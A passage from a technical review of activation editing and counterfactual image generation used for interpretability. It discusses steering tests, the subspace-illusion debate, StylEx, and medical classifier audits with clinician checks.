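Here x′ is the edited activation and m is the average of natural activations that have the values the edit should produce. In a language model with about 7 billion parameters, giving this penalty a small weight reduced the divergence without changing the accuracy of the edits. In a small synthetic network with ten classes, a version of the penalty restricted to the edited dimensions reduced the distance between edited and natural activations from 0.032 to 0.007, and accuracy was above 99% with or without it. The directions found with this version also worked better on classes left out of training.

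Grant and colleagues acknowledge that reducing divergence doesn't rule out hidden pathways, and that their method doesn't distinguish harmful divergence from harmless. The method also needs natural examples of the desired result, so it can't help with a combination that never occurs in the data. With a single raw unit, there is no direction to train, so the editor can only choose a more natural value.

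Editors can at least measure how far an edited activation diverges from natural ones. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) compares edited and unedited activations in the language model Gemma 3. The edits changed an activation's length by a factor of 0.91 to 1.10, within the natural range of 0.90 to 1.11. The cosine similarity between edited and unedited activations stayed above 0.99, but the natural range starts at 0.997, so some edits may have fallen outside it. Such checks can also miss a problem in a single unit, because an activation with thousands of entries can keep nearly the same length and direction even if one entry takes a value that never occurs naturally.

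### Whether later steps use the edited value

*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) proposes a stricter test of whether an edit has changed what the model represents. An edit passes if later steps of the computation process the edited value as they would a natural one.

Researchers trained a language model to follow a series of moves and write down the current state after each. One part of the state, a hidden bit, depends on the order of the moves. They flipped the model's internal representation of this bit without changing the written text. The model then applied the next move to the edited state in 80% of cases under one set of rules and 91% under another, compared with about 2% for random edits of the same kind. When they changed the next move, the answer changed to match, so the edit had given the model a new state to compute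 from, not just pushed it towards one fixed answer.

A further test applied steering vectors to two word tasks, putting verbs into the past tense with a Qwen model and translating English into Spanish with a Llama model. The examples in the prompts had shuffled answers, which hid the task, and the vector had to restore it. The table shows how much each edit raised the model's preference for the right answer. A score of 1 is the gain from copying in the activations of a prompt with correct answers at the chosen layer and all later ones.

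| Edit at one layer | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the activation from the correct prompt | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Add the steering vector, scaled to the natural difference between prompts | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Add the steering vector at its usual strength | 0.544 | 0.824 |

At its usual strength, the steering vector was 77 times as long as the typical natural difference in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. Copying the natural activation at that layer did almost nothing, so the vector can't have worked by recreating it. In Qwen, three other structured directions of the same length worked at least as well, with scores of 0.61 to 0.67. Shih and colleagues studied only one task and layer per model, chosen because steering worked well there, so the result doesn't show how common this is.

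A similar check is possible for images. After adding glasses, the editor can turn the head with a second edit. If the glasses turn with it, the later layers process the edited value much as they process ordinary glasses.

### The subspace illusion and the reply

Makelov and colleagues describe a way for an edit along a direction to succeed even though the model doesn't use that direction. The edit copies the value along a unit vector v from one input's activation, x_A, to another's, x_B:

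x_B′ = x_B + (v·x_A − v·x_B)v

The smallest example is a network that returns its input. An input x produces three hidden values (x, 0, x), and the output is 0 times the first, plus 2 times the second, plus the third. The output therefore comes entirely from the third value. The first varies with the input but has no effect on the output, while the second is always 0, although changing it would change the output.

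The direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 combines the first two hidden values and leaves out the third. Copying along v from an input of 5 to an input of 1 changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if the edit had copied the third value. In the cartoon-face example, the equivalent direction combines unit C, which responds to glasses but has no outgoing connections, with unit B, which can draw glasses but never turns on without an edit. Copying along this direction turns B on because the two inputs differ in C.

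Makelov and colleagues looked for this in GPT-2 Small, using sentences that name two people and then repeat one of the names. If Mary and John are at a store and John hands some milk to someone, the model fills in "Mary". Earlier work had found that the eighth MLP layer contributes very little to this task, but they used distributed alignment search to find a direction there that seemed to carry the order of the names. They then removed the part of the direction that the next weights map to zero and repeated the edit. They did the same for a direction in the residual stream, the running total that all layers read from and add to. In the table, 100% in the middle column means that the edit cancelled the model's average preference for the right name.

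| What the edit copied | Reduction in preference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| The whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without the ignored part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the ignored part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Most of the MLP direction's effect depended on a part that has no influence by itself, and copying the whole layer didn't help at all. The residual-stream direction kept most of its effect, so it is a much better candidate for what the model uses.

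Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include the developers of distributed alignment search, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They regard these cases as facts about how networks distribute information. Natural activations often vary along directions that the next weights ignore, so a genuine direction may also have a component that those weights ignore.

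They support this by applying the test to the third hidden value of the small network, which does carry the signal. Removing the ignored part changes the direction (0, 0, 1) to (0, 0.4, 0.2), and they calculate that the edit then gives 1.8 instead of 5. But they get 1.8 only because they leave the vector shortened. Scaled to length one, as the formula above requires, it changes the hidden values to (1, 1.6, 1.8), and the output is 5 again. The supposedly illusory direction also passes when scaled this way, because a network with one output has only one direction that affects that output. This small network therefore can't show whether the test works.

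The critics regard a flip rate of 4.2% as a failure to find anything. They also warn that a small change in probability, from 0.505 to 0.5025, would count as a 50% reduction in preference. That is true, but GPT-2 typically favoured the right name by about 33 to 1, and halving its log-odds would reduce this to about 6 to 1, a much larger change in probability. Makelov and colleagues also argue that several components share the signal, so changing one alone need not flip the answer. The objection to a second experiment, on factual recall, is more serious. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so it may not work for other facts.

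Wu, Geiger and colleagues repeated the name experiment and got almost the same flip rates, 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP layer. The dispute is therefore mostly about what to call the result. Either kind of direction works for controlling the output, but anyone who claims the model uses a direction should report both versions of the edit and test them on new examples.

### StylEx: editing a generator to explain a classifier

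Edits can also help explain a second model. If adding glasses to a face makes an age classifier predict an older age, the classifier may be using glasses to estimate age. An image edited this way is called a counterfactual image. This test depends heavily on whether the edit changed anything else, but not on whether the generator normally uses the edited unit.

Lang, Gandelsman and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining in Style*, built a system called StylEx for this purpose. An ordinary generator may leave out details that the classifier depends on. When they trained one on retinal photographs without the classifier, for example, it produced only healthy-looking retinas. StylEx therefore trains a StyleGAN2 generator together with the classifier C, which stays fixed. An encoder E turns a photograph x into a code, and the generator rebuilds the photograph as x′ from that code and the classifier's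 output C(x). The training loss is

L = L_adv + L_reg + L_rec + KL(C(x′) ‖ C(x)).

The first two terms are standard for StyleGAN2. L_rec compares the pixels, LPIPS features and codes of the original and rebuilt pictures. The last term penalises the generator if the classifier's outputs for the two pictures differ.

A search called AttFind then looks for single style coordinates that affect the classifier:

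1. Collect pictures that the classifier does not assign to the target class.
2. In each picture, move every style coordinate up and down separately, and record the change in the target class's logit.
3. Average the changes over the pictures. Discard any coordinate that raises the logit in both directions.
4. Keep the coordinate and direction with the largest average increase.
5. Set aside the pictures in which this coordinate had a large effect, and repeat the search on the rest.

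Lang and colleagues tested how often changing up to ten of these coordinates flipped the classifier's output, using 1,000 random pictures for each classifier. They compared AttFind with the StyleSpace method described earlier, which ranks coordinates using example pictures.

| Classifier | StyleSpace ranking, ordinary generator | AttFind, ordinary generator | AttFind, StylEx generator |
|---|---|---|---|
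| Retinal disease | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100% |
| Perceived age | 16.9% | 93.0% | 93.9% |
| Healthy or sick leaves | 14.6% | 58.2% | 91.2% |
| Perceived gender | 14.3% | 82.7% | 83.2% |
| Wild cat species | 11.8% | 18.9% | 66.7% |
| Cats or dogs | 1.0% | 15.7% | 25.0% |

For faces, nearly all the improvement came from the search. Training with the classifier mattered most for leaves, wild cats and retinas, where the relevant details are finer. AttFind has an advantage in this comparison because it selects coordinates by their effect on the classifier, which is also what the test measures. Flips also often needed several coordinates. For cats and dogs, flipping 94% of the pictures took 40 coordinates.

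In a user study, participants saw animations of two edits and picked the one that showed the same attribute as a pair of examples. They were right 92% to 98% of the time with StylEx, depending on the classifier, and 65% to 91% with the StyleSpace ranking. The two methods were almost equal for leaves. Other participants described each edit in one to four words, and all of them used "glasses" for the coordinate with the largest effect on perceived age. The study shows that people can recognise the attributes and tell them apart, but it didn't test whether the edits also changed anything less noticeable.

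Lang and colleagues stress that the edits show what changes the classifier's output. Those changes may reflect the classifier's biases and may differ from what would change the true label. They later applied StylEx to retinal photographs, photographs of the outside of the eye and chest X-rays. The review *Generative AI in clinical (2020–2025)* describes that work as a way to form hypotheses and notes that the method can't establish causes.

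### When the generator's correlations look like the classifier's

Suppose an age classifier uses only wrinkles, and a generator's glasses unit also adds wrinkles because the two were correlated in its training photographs. Switching on the unit raises the classifier's age estimate. A viewer who notices the glasses but not the faint wrinkles will conclude that the classifier uses glasses, although the association between glasses and wrinkles exists only in the generator. One check is to copy just the glasses from the edited picture onto the original and run the classifier again.

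Edits also can't reveal that the classifier uses a detail if the generator can't produce that detail, as with the retinas that all came out healthy.

Min, You and colleagues (2026) report in *An Interpretable Local Editing Model for Counterfactual Medical Image Generation* that existing methods for adding or removing disease in chest X-rays also change demographic attributes. Their model limits each edit to a region, which helps prevent unwanted changes elsewhere in the image but can't separate two attributes that overlap in that region.

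*Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues, September 2026) describes a method that works without a generator. Given a scan that the classifier labels healthy, the method finds the most similar scan labelled diseased and identifies the pixels in it that are sufficient for that label. It then moves pixel values in a small area of the healthy scan step by step towards the values of those pixels, until the label changes to diseased. If that fails, it tries a larger area. On brain scans and skin photographs, the edited images stayed closer to the originals than images produced by generators did.

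This removes the generator's correlations, but a doctor may not recognise the result as disease. Kelly and colleagues accept this limitation because they aim to audit the classifier. The altered patch may also be unlike anything in the classifier's training data, in which case the change in classification could come from a hidden pathway that real scans never activate.

Goldwasser and Hooker (2025), in *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks*, keep the generator but add a list of what changed. They encode a picture as z and repeatedly update it by

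z ← z + η∇f(G(z)),

where G is the generator, f is the classifier's score and η is the step size, until the score reaches a target. This changes many latent values at once. Separate predictors then estimate how much each labelled attribute changed. For classifiers of youth, attractiveness and gender, makeup, lipstick and arched eyebrows were among the largest changes over 100 edited faces.

These scores describe the edited picture and don't show which of the changes affected the classifier. If the generator usually draws lipstick and makeup together, both will get high scores even if the classifier uses only one. The scores can also miss changes. One gender edit shortened the person's hair, but this change had no score because CelebA has no label for hair length. Some pictures differed from the originals even before the edit because the generator couldn't reproduce them accurately.

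### Audits with human checks

In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues (2023) had dermatologists record what else changed. The researchers audited five systems that distinguish melanoma from harmless lesions, including two smartphone apps. For each system, they trained one generator on each of two image collections. The generator made two versions of each photograph, one that the system classified as benign and one that it classified as malignant.

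Comparing these two versions with each other, instead of with the original, cancels any change the generator makes to every picture. DeGrave and colleagues also altered the generator's training to discourage changes that don't affect the system's answer. Two dermatologists then independently listed the differences without knowing which version was which. The audit covered thousands of images.

Darker pigmentation in the lesion was the most common difference for every system, and dermatologists also treat it as a warning sign. But the systems also responded to the texture of the surrounding skin and the colour balance of the photograph, which could make them unreliable. DeGrave and colleagues warn that how often a difference appears depends partly on the generator and on what dermatologists can see. Opposing pairs can't separate attributes that the generator always changes together, because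 they will all differ within the pair.

*Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms* (2020) used human labels to measure the errors of two gender classifiers. A generator produced grids of faces that varied in attributes such as skin tone and hair length. People labelled every face, so the analysis could use what each picture showed instead of what the edit was meant to produce. The generated faces were more evenly balanced across attributes than ordinary photograph collections, and the experiment indicated different biases in the classifiers than those collections did.

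*Development and validation of an AI algorithm* reports that eye specialists could hardly tell edited retinal images from real ones. Such images may be useful for teaching, but a realistic image can still contain changes that don't affect the classifier's output.

### Practitioners using edits to debug a model

Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues (2026), in *From Attribution to Action*, watched eight machine-learning researchers and engineers use edits to debug CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. The participants saw which sparse autoencoder features had contributed most to a wrong answer, and could use a slider to set each feature's activity anywhere from zero to twice its original value. In one task, words placed over a picture misled the model. In the other, changing a person's gender from male to female made the model predict a lower-status job.

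All eight participants corrected both errors, averaging 2.1 attempts on the first task and 1.5 on the second. Seven tested features by suppressing them, and only two by strengthening them. After using the slider, six based their trust in the explanations on how the model had responded. One called a successful removal "a proof for the hypothesis", although it shows only that the feature mattered for that picture. Three worried about effects on other features, and three doubted that fixing one picture would fix others.

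The tasks were easy, with visible causes and a fixed order, so the perfect success rate is weak evidence about subtler faults. One participant corrected the first error on the fourth attempt without recognising the problem or identifying the feature responsible. Labarta and colleagues count this as a benefit of exploring with edits, but it also shows that someone can fix a model's answer without understanding why it was wrong.
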